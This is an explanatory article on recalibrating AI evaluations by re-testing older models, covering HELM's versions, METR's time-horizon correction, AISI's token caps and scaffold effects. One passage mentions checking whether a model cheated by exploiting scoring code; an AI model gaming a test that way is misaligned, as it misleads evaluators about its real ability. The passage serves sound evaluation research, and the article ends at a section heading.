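# Re-testing older AI models to calibrate new evaluation methods

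## What a reference panel of older models is

A reference panel is a set of older AI models that evaluators keep and re-test whenever they change their evaluation method. Models and tests both change quickly, which makes scores hard to interpret. If a new model scores higher on a new test than an older model did on an old test, evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether the model or the test made the difference. Re-testing the panel helps because, as long as the older models stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the method or from chance.

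The testing method alone can determine which of two models scores higher. Google reported a score of 90.04% for its model Gemini Ultra on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the two companies used different methods. GPT-4 answered after seeing five worked examples, the usual procedure at the time, while Gemini Ultra reasoned step by step under a more elaborate procedure. Under the usual procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Mai and Liang work on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmarking project at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models that set out to end comparisons between models tested differently.

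### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The protocol is everything about a test run other than the model and the tasks: prompts, tools, token budget (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), number of attempts and scoring. Many recent tests need a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to show its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

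Benchmarks become less useful over time because of saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained "cheating" models on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM Lite, one of the later HELM benchmarks.

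When evaluators replace a worn-out benchmark, they need a link, which is a fitted rule that converts results on one test to the scale of another. An anchor is a model that takes both tests or an item that appears in both, and the models in a reference panel serve as anchors. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty on one scale. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

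METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models complete long tasks, reports its results as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is how long it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double.

### What goes into a score

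Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. The audit begins by writing out everything on which a score depends. With some of the subscripts left out, the equation reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the observed score. The small letters show where it came from: $m$ is the model, $b$ the benchmark family, $v$ the version of the benchmark, $p$ the prompting or agent protocol, $r$ the resource budget of the run, $j$ the judge or scoring procedure, and $t$ the date. $\theta$ is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly and may have several dimensions. The function $h$ describes how one version of a benchmark turns ability into a score under a given protocol, budget and judge, and $\varepsilon$ is error. Costa's $p$ is narrower than the usual sense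 of "protocol", which includes $p$, $r$ and $j$.

Several of these letters stand for details that can affect a model's score. The version matters because a test can be corrected after its release. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) introduced an Arabic-language leaderboard with a bug that left out passages some questions depended on. The corrected release, version 2.0.0, gave slightly different scores for the same models on nominally the same test. The budget matters because, as Costa notes, scores at one fixed budget can understate what models can do or even change their ranking. The judge matters wherever another AI model does the grading. When the HELM team adopted Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, they found that the official grading prompt led the judge model to misread long wrong answers, so they replaced the prompt. The date matters partly because a company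 can alter a model it serves without changing the name.

Costa calls the equation an accounting identity, a way to make the assumptions behind a trend explicit, and does not fit it to data. The equation also shows why a single new score settles so little, since the score on the left depends on every term on the right. Re-running an older model under a new method holds $m$ fixed while $v$, $p$, $r$ or $j$ changes, and running the new model beside it changes $m$ while the method stays fixed. Comparing an old model's old score with a new model's new score holds neither the model nor the method fixed.

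### Three designs

Methods for comparing models across tests are easiest to picture using a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.

In a full re-run, evaluators run every model on every test themselves under one protocol, so any two models' results are directly comparable without statistical adjustment. This takes a lot of work, and the work recurs because evaluators must run all the old models on each new test and each new model on all the old tests.

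An overlapping subset requires fewer runs. Evaluators run only some of the older models on the new test and use those models' results to compare it with the old one. When METR revised its time horizon test, for instance, seven of the models in Costa's record had results on both versions. For a HELM benchmark on very long documents, Stanford CRFM (2025) picked models that had done well on its general leaderboard and found that the two rankings nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Because the researchers chose only strong performers, that figure is weak evidence about how the two tests would compare for weaker models.

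A stitched record uses statistics to combine scores that have already been published. It is cheap and can include models that nobody can run any longer, but its scores reflect every difference in protocol among the sources. Published scores for the same model can vary widely. Stanford CRFM collected published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found four figures for the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5: 51.4%, 55.3%, 58.1% and 71.6%. The gaps in a stitched record also follow a pattern. In Costa's audit of 62 models, the 26 that had a METR time horizon were all closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the trained parameters) private. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had one.

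The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses this method, but builds its scale from runs with a fixed scaffold and a controlled token budget.

A standing reference panel is the best choice for the overlapping subset, the models tested with both the old and new methods. Each change of method then requires a modest number of extra runs instead of retesting every model in the table. The weak point is the choice of models, because the link between old and new results can only be as good as the few models it is based on.

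### How far anyone keeps a fixed panel

As far as public documents show, no organisation has declared a reference panel of older models. METR, Epoch AI, HELM, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all use older models or older results, but none appears to have published a list of models that it commits to re-running whenever its methods change. Costa treats such a panel as something still to be built. The audit calls for "designed anchor panels" at each benchmark revision, with models that span the previous range of scores and several model families. It also lists a "repeated open-weight sentinel panel" among nine requirements for better evidence. Open weights suit this purpose because anyone with a copy can run the same model again years later.

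Some sets of models are nevertheless fixed in effect. One is the set that METR happened to measure on both versions of its test. Another comes from a June 2025 project in which Stanford researchers fitted the Rasch model to HELM's stored results, which covered 183 models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. They published each question's estimated difficulty so that others could test new models on a small, well-chosen selection. Anyone who uses those difficulties is measuring a new model against the 183, even if nobody runs the 183 again. The set came from five existing leaderboards, so it contains models HELM had already tested rather than models chosen for linking.

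A reference panel differs from a leaderboard, although a leaderboard also holds many models and often some old ones. A leaderboard is meant to rank the models people can use now. Stanford CRFM's documentation page *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes the project's leaderboards as covering "recent models". If an older model stays on the page with only its original score, readers can't see how a later change of method affected its result, because that requires a second score from a re-test.

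Human baselines, the results of people on the same tasks, help interpret a score by showing what it would take a person to match it. They are poorly suited to comparing results over time because a second round usually brings in different people with different skills and tools, and anyone who returns may remember the tasks. A stored model can take the same test again with no memory of the first attempt. Costa warns against treating one historical human score as a "fixed species-level constant" and asks evaluators to define the population and match the tools and time limits.

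Researchers also use older models for unrelated reasons. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) studied how to make benchmarking cheaper, using the stored scores of 37 models from one version of HELM and checking its recommendations on seven models added in the next version. Older models can also serve as graders. HELM's 2025 benchmark used the May 2024 release of GPT-4o as one of three judges. That model is part of the protocol, so withdrawing it would change the benchmark.

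### HELM, the first large full re-run

Before *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), anyone comparing language models had to piece together sparse results from different sources. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reviewed the published results of more than 40 models and found 405 datasets in use among them. HELM tests models on scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, and 16 of these form its core. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The original papers for Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no datasets in common. The team found no public results for some models, including Yandex's YaLM.

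Scores on the same dataset were not always comparable. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, some researchers reported accuracy after extra training on the task, while others reported accuracy from prompting alone. Even among prompted results, Liang and colleagues found that changing how a model was prompted could move its score on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. A record that combined these scores would have mixed differences between models with differences in protocol that were at least as large.

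The team re-tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, of which 16 were core and 26 targeted particular skills or risks. It gave each model the same prompts, with five worked examples, and measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The average share of core scenarios on which each model had been tested rose from 17.9% to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models account for the missing 4%. The 4,939 runs used about 12 billion tokens. Fees for the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours.

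Even under identical conditions, the comparison was not fully neutral. The paper concedes that some models may be better suited to other prompts, and it reports only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models were. In the launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee wrote that they could not test Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla because they lacked access. Still, the 2022 table was the first to give later evaluators results for 30 models on a common set of tests, with the raw prompts and answers open to inspection.

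### What later versions kept

The HELM team then built new benchmarks on the same software, and the original became HELM Classic. Each launch changed both the tests and the models. The table compares the models the team listed at each version's launch, and later updates added more models.

| Version | Launch | Models | Tests | Carried over from earlier lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | 30 | 42 scenarios | – |
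| HELM Lite | December 2023 | 31 | 10 scenarios | one: OpenAI's text-davinci-002 |
| HELM MMLU | May 2024 | 25 | MMLU, all 57 subjects | at least ten from HELM Lite |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | 22 | 5 scenarios | none in identical form |

HELM Lite was cheaper to run than HELM Classic, but it also changed what was tested and how. Liang, Mai and colleagues explain in *HELM Lite* that the new benchmark dropped the robustness and fairness checks, whose results had closely tracked accuracy, and an information-retrieval task that was too expensive. It also dropped calibration because users could no longer see the probabilities behind many newer models' answers, an example of how new models can force a change of method. It added scenarios in medicine, law and translation. HELM Classic had repeated each test with three random selections of worked examples, while HELM Lite used one. Newer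 assistant models such as GPT-4 and Claude also needed an extra instruction to answer in the required format.

Only text-davinci-002, the most accurate model of 2022, appears on both launch lists. One shared model can show that scores changed, but not whether another model's score would have changed by the same amount.

Versions were also hard to compare because HELM Classic and HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over scenarios. This number depends on which other models are in the table. When HELM Classic grew from 37 models to 44 between two versions, an older model's win rate could change even though its answers had not. This is a serious defect for a reference panel, where an older model's score should change only when the method does. HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score. Stanford CRFM said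 this was both because of this dependence and because tiny differences in score could flip a rank.

HELM MMLU comes closest to serving the purpose of a reference panel, because it re-tested models whose earlier results on the same benchmark were known. Mai and Liang compared the developers' reported scores with HELM's for 25 models. Many agreed closely. The largest gap was 5.0 percentage points, for Claude 2.1, which scored 78.5% in Anthropic's report and 73.5% in HELM's test. GPT-4's reported score was 86.4%, and HELM measured 82.4%.

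All eight closed models in the table scored lower with HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open-weight models scored slightly higher. So subtracting a constant from every score would not correct for the change of protocol. With a panel of only Meta's Llama 2 models, which gained about half a point each, the change would have seemed to make almost no difference.

HELM's own prompts may be part of the explanation, because the team could not keep them identical for every model. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until the team told it to answer with a single letter. Developers may also have tuned their prompts to their own models, but many did not publish enough detail for anyone to check.

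By March 2025 the older tests were becoming less useful, and HELM Capabilities used five scenarios chosen partly because they were not saturated. MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU. Models now reasoned step by step before answering, and three AI judges graded the results on two of the scenarios. No model appeared on the launch lists of both HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities. The closest match was Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, but HELM Lite had tested the base version and HELM Capabilities tested the version trained to follow instructions. Replacing every model was reasonable for a leaderboard, whose readers want to know about current models, but it meant that nobody could use the launch lists alone to work out how a HELM Capabilities score relates to a HELM Lite score.

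The series has stopped growing. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* confirms that HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Volunteers keep the software running as far as they can, and the code and leaderboards remain public. A panel could therefore still use the older models' stored prompts and answers. Outsiders can use the code to evaluate newer models themselves, and the maintainers accept additions of notable models to the software. They would first have to check that the old scenarios and models still run because, according to the policy, both may break as providers change their interfaces and retire models.

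## Telling a change of method from a change in the models

To tell whether results changed because of a better model or a better way of testing, evaluators need results for an older and a newer model under both the old and the new method.

### The two-by-two comparison

In an invented example, an older model solves 40% of the tasks under the old method and 70% under the new one, while a newer model goes from 60% to 90%.

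| | Old method | New method | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Newer model | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Capability change | 20 points | 20 points | Interaction: 0 points |

The method effect is the change in one model's score when only the method changes. The capability change is the gap between the two models under a single method. The interaction is the amount by which the method effect differs between the models. With $Y$ for the score, $O$ and $N$ for the older and newer model, and 1 and 2 for the old and new method, it is:

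$$I = (Y_{N2} - Y_{N1}) - (Y_{O2} - Y_{O1})$$

Someone who saw only the older model's original 40% and the newer model's latest 90% would conclude that models had improved by 50 points. The full table shows that 30 of those points came from the change of method and 20 from the change in models.

The interaction is zero only because the table uses percentage points. The Rasch model and METR's time horizon both work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the older model gains about 1.25 (from −0.41 to 0.85) and the newer model gains about 1.79 (from 0.41 to 2.20), so the interaction is about 0.54. The new method multiplied the older model's odds of success by 3.5 and the newer model's by 6.

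Both descriptions are correct. With the new method, each model solved 30 more tasks per hundred. This removed three quarters of the newer model's 40 failures per hundred, but only half of the older model's 60. Percentage points are useful for knowing how many more tasks a model will finish. Log-odds are more useful near the top of a test, where percentages have little room to rise.

The choice of scale matters most when one cell of the table is empty. Evaluators often test a new model only with the new method. To estimate its score under the old method, they have to assume that the change of method has the same effect on both models. The missing score is 60% if the effects are equal in percentage points, or 72% if they are equal in log-odds. The same three results therefore imply a capability change of either 20 or 32 points under the old method, and they provide no basis for choosing between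 the two.

Some interactions remain on every scale. If the new method raises one model's score and lowers another's, no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can make the two effects equal.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a score, because it combines the errors of four results. With 100 tasks, one attempt at each and independent errors, the interaction in the example would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for each score. Evaluators who observed no interaction could not rule out a true interaction of 15 points. Repeating attempts and using the same tasks in all four cells help reduce this error.

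### Testing the premises

The comparison assumes that the models have not changed, that the systems serving them are stable, and that the new method helps all models equally.

A model's name is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. AISI received two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and tested them on simulated company networks, which the model attacks starting from inside. The newer checkpoint completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), no model had completed the second network before. If AISI had changed its method between the two checkpoints and recorded only the model's name, it could have attributed the newer checkpoint's better results to the new method.

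Faults in serving can look like method effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. A bug in communication with the provider broke some runs, mostly those of Anthropic's models with the two more elaborate scaffolds. When broken runs were counted as failures, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 13 percentage points apart on the easier of the two levels and 14 points apart on the harder one. Leaving out the affected runs cut the gap to 3 points on the easier level and widened it to 28 on the harder one.

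Leaving out broken runs isn't always safer, because a defect may affect some kinds of task more often than others. Starace also tried keeping only the questions on which every combination of model and scaffold had at least one error-free run, and those results stayed close to the smaller figure for the harder level. The 28-point gap therefore depends partly on how one treats broken runs.

The hardest of the three conditions to meet is that the change of method helps all models equally. In HELM's re-test of MMLU, for example, closed models lost points while most open-weight models gained slightly. Even a change that involves no new runs can affect models differently.

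### METR's correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons and recalculated them from stored results. It did not rerun any models, so altered weights, faulty serving and luck in new runs could not have contributed to the change in the figures. This makes the correction an unusually clear example of a change in method alone. METR's January revision was a less clear example because it combined extra tasks with new evaluation infrastructure, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

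Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. The current test has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, $p$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

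Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

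METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. It looks for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The mistake was an extra term that penalised steep curves. If $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results, the old calculation in effect maximised:

$$C\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

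Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to avoid extreme estimates. Here it made every curve shallower than the results justified. METR left the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising $C$ to 100,000.

A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. Suppose, in another invented example, that the results fix a strong model's success rate at 90% on one-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at 9 hours with $\beta = 1$, and at about 11.5 hours with $\beta = 0.9$. For a weak model with a success rate of 10% on one-hour tasks, the same change in $\beta$ shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. The horizon of a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks stays at one hour. The real fit uses all the tasks, but the reasoning is similar. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so only a few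 results limit how far the curve can stretch to the right.

The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At 80% reliability, by contrast, the penalty had lowered horizons for models in general, and the correction affected earlier models more.

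A 20% change is small next to the sampling uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. But the error was systematic. The penalty raised strong models' horizons and lowered weak models', which made progress over time look somewhat faster than the stored runs supported.

METR also tried other reasonable analyses on the same runs. They mostly affected the newest models.

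| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | up to 20% lower | smaller |
| Use a different curve for success rates | up to 35% lower | generally smaller |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | mostly within 5–10% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller |
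| Adjust for errors in task lengths | about 36% lower for Opus 4.6 | little effect before Opus 4.5 |

Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive because its horizon is close to the end of the task range. When METR changed the data so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's few failures on easy tasks had been making the whole curve shallower. The result for private tasks has a different cause. Almost all of it comes from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

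A change of analysis can also shift all the horizons by similar proportions, which barely affects the trend. If a correction multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, which the usual calculation of human times leaves out. Horizons rose by 28–47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

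Time horizons have a problem of scale similar to that of the percentages in the invented example. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and analysed 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A new method that multiplies two models' horizons by the same factor may still have helped one far more than the other.

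The table of analyses shows that reference panel members well inside the range of tasks will show little effect from a change of analysis that greatly affects a model near the edge. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

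### One protocol for all, or the best setup for each model

When models respond differently to a method, evaluators have to decide whether to run every model under the same protocol or look for the setup in which each model does best.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues for the shared protocol when the aim is to compare models. The scaffold should be identical for all models, or at least give them equivalent information and allow equivalent actions. Evaluators who tune a separate scaffold for each model are comparing agent systems, which are combinations of model and software. This can be reasonable, and it may be what a customer wants to know, but an improvement in the combination doesn't prove that the model itself improved.

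METR's current practice is closer to using the best setup for each model. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the new model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the main test, with six attempts at each task. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and whether the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the task.

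The weakness of this approach is that evaluators can put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study and gave the rest lighter treatment. Part of a measured gap between models could then come from the difference in tuning. A reference panel has the same problem if evaluators spend weeks on a new release and re-run the older models with whatever settings they used last time. To keep the comparison fair, they would have to tune the older models again too.

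A shared protocol avoids unequal effort, but the choice of scaffold still affects which of a model's abilities are measured, because scaffolds change which tasks a model solves as well as how many. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model attempted a set of software issues under five scaffolds. It solved 184 issues under at least one scaffold, but no more than 147 under any single scaffold, and only 52 under all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly found that on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%. Opus 4.5 inspected images in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 62% with another.

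The obvious remedy is to test every model with every scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this for scientific tasks, so readers can see directly what the model and the scaffold each contribute. This extends the two-by-two comparison to more models and scaffolds, and the number of runs grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of scaffolds.

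### AISI's cyber time horizons and the token cap

AISI has kept the same protocol throughout its cybersecurity series, and its results show a drawback of doing so. The tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task and reports time horizons at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

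AISI kept the cap so low to make results comparable over time, and because without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon for them. The suite's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

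AISI acknowledges that the cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It affects the newest models most because they can do longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A model that can handle only short tasks will therefore rarely reach the cap, while one that could do a day's work may run out of tokens before it finishes, and the evaluators will record a failure.

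AISI measured the effect by comparing the same models' horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and raised the horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The second gain was more than three times the first in hours, but the two were close as multiples, at about sixfold and sevenfold. Doubling times depend on multiples, so the larger budget steepens the trend only if older models gain by a smaller factor than newer ones. Older models did gain by a smaller factor, and the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5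 million.

AISI calculated the smaller-budget results by counting a run as a failure if the model had not succeeded within a given number of tokens. One large-budget run therefore yields a score for every smaller budget, and the comparison adds no random variation from running the model again. The method assumes that a model with 50 million tokens available starts work in much the same way as one with 2.5 million. A model informed that few tokens remain may try to finish sooner, so a real run at the lower cap could turn out differently.

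Other tests show how much the budget effect depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. The models covered three successive generations at Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4). Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

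| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

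On HealthBench, an evaluator could raise the budget more than 600-fold and hardly need to adjust older scores. On FrontierMath, the adjustment would be large and uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 points, with a margin of 11.0, on a version of the test with only 12 problems. The two oldest models also stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept gaining as the budget grew. Evaluators who re-tested only those two would underestimate how much the larger budget helps a newer model. If they had no score for the newer model at the old budget, they would mistake the part of the budget's effect they missed for progress in the models.

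Findings differ somewhat on what newer models do with extra tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend over time in the gain per token, although newer models scored higher and could use larger budgets. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because older and newer models may gain at a similar rate until the older ones reach their limit, after which only the newer ones keep improving. The interaction between model and budget would then be small if measured only at low budgets, but large if the budgets tested extended past the older model's limit.

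A budget that was fair when evaluators chose it can become unfair as newer models arrive. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. A short time limit was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models' scores stopped rising after a few hours of work, but it may hold back newer models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting the whole curve of score against budget. For a reference panel, this would mean storing each older model's score at many budgets, which a single long run can provide.

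### How much of AISI's revision came from the method

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. AISI describes the revision as an acceleration. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

A switch from 50% to 80% reliability cannot explain the change in the estimated doubling time, because the November estimate was 8 months at both levels. No single model can explain it either, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time from the February calculation.

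But that check holds the method fixed and removes only one model at a time. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and uses the cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's post gives no starting date, model list or token limit for the November estimate. If November's trend began earlier, it would have included a slower period, and the later start alone could have shortened the estimated doubling time. Several new models together, or any change to the tasks or scaffold, could have had the same effect.

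The evidence doesn't show how much of the revision came from the method, or whether any of it did. A change of method could have an effect of about the right size. The revision made the trend about 70% steeper, and in AISI's later experiment, changing only the token budget made it about 60% steeper. But AISI kept its token cap for comparability, so a higher budget is unlikely to have caused this revision. The simplest test would be to apply the February procedure to the models AISI had in November. If the result were still about 8 months, the newer models would be responsible for the change, and if it were about 4.7 months, the method would be.

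Two further results make a real acceleration more plausible. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This result is only partly independent, since METR and AISI test many of the same models and both rely on human completion times. The second result is the doubling time of 67 to 91 days reported for the past year's models at 2.5 million tokens, which is well below the 4.7 months (about 143 days) at the same cap. The token budget can't explain that difference, although the shorter period and details of the fit may contribute.

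### METR's scaffold test

Critics of METR's time horizons have often objected that METR tests models with general-purpose scaffolds, while programmers use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If models performed much better in those products, METR's horizons would be too low, especially for models designed to work with them.

METR tested the objection on two models. It already had a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It also had one for GPT-5 with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. METR then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

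METR used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn from the existing results, to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them. That result favors Triframe, but METR did not find either difference statistically significant.

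Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. The specialised products might have needed more, so METR gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code four times as many, and its preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also read tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

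The test is good evidence against a very large advantage for Claude Code or Codex on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence that they make no difference, because METR's horizons have wide margins of error that could hide a moderate gain. METR also used somewhat rough versions of the products, and thinks better prompting could have improved them moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, although the METR researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. People mostly use these products interactively, while the model works alone on METR's tasks. In some runs, GPT-5 with Codex ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

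The design also leaves the interaction unmeasured, because the two models had no scaffold in common. METR has preliminary results for the opposite pairings of its own scaffolds, and they suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If this holds up, no change of scale can remove the interaction. Someone who used GPT-5 alone to estimate the effect of moving from ReAct to Triframe would predict an improvement for Opus 4.5 but find a decline.

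Starace's experiment on GAIA found much bigger effects. It compared ReAct with two scaffolds that add planning, one of which also has a separate role for reviewing progress. The scaffold's effect, measured in log-odds, differed significantly between models however Starace treated the broken runs. Before running the study, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this. On the harder level, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds once the broken runs were left out. The multi-role scaffold beat ReAct only among Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only about 4 to 6 points apart.

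These results don't contradict METR's, since different scaffolds may work better for web research than for long programming tasks. Starace's study could also overstate the gaps. The ReAct version had different web tools from the other two, so some of the apparent scaffold effect may come from the tools. The gap between the best and worst of three noisy scores also tends to be larger than the true gap. Even so, the differences between model families are a reason not to correct one company's scores with re-tests of another company's models.

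### Newer elicitation on older models

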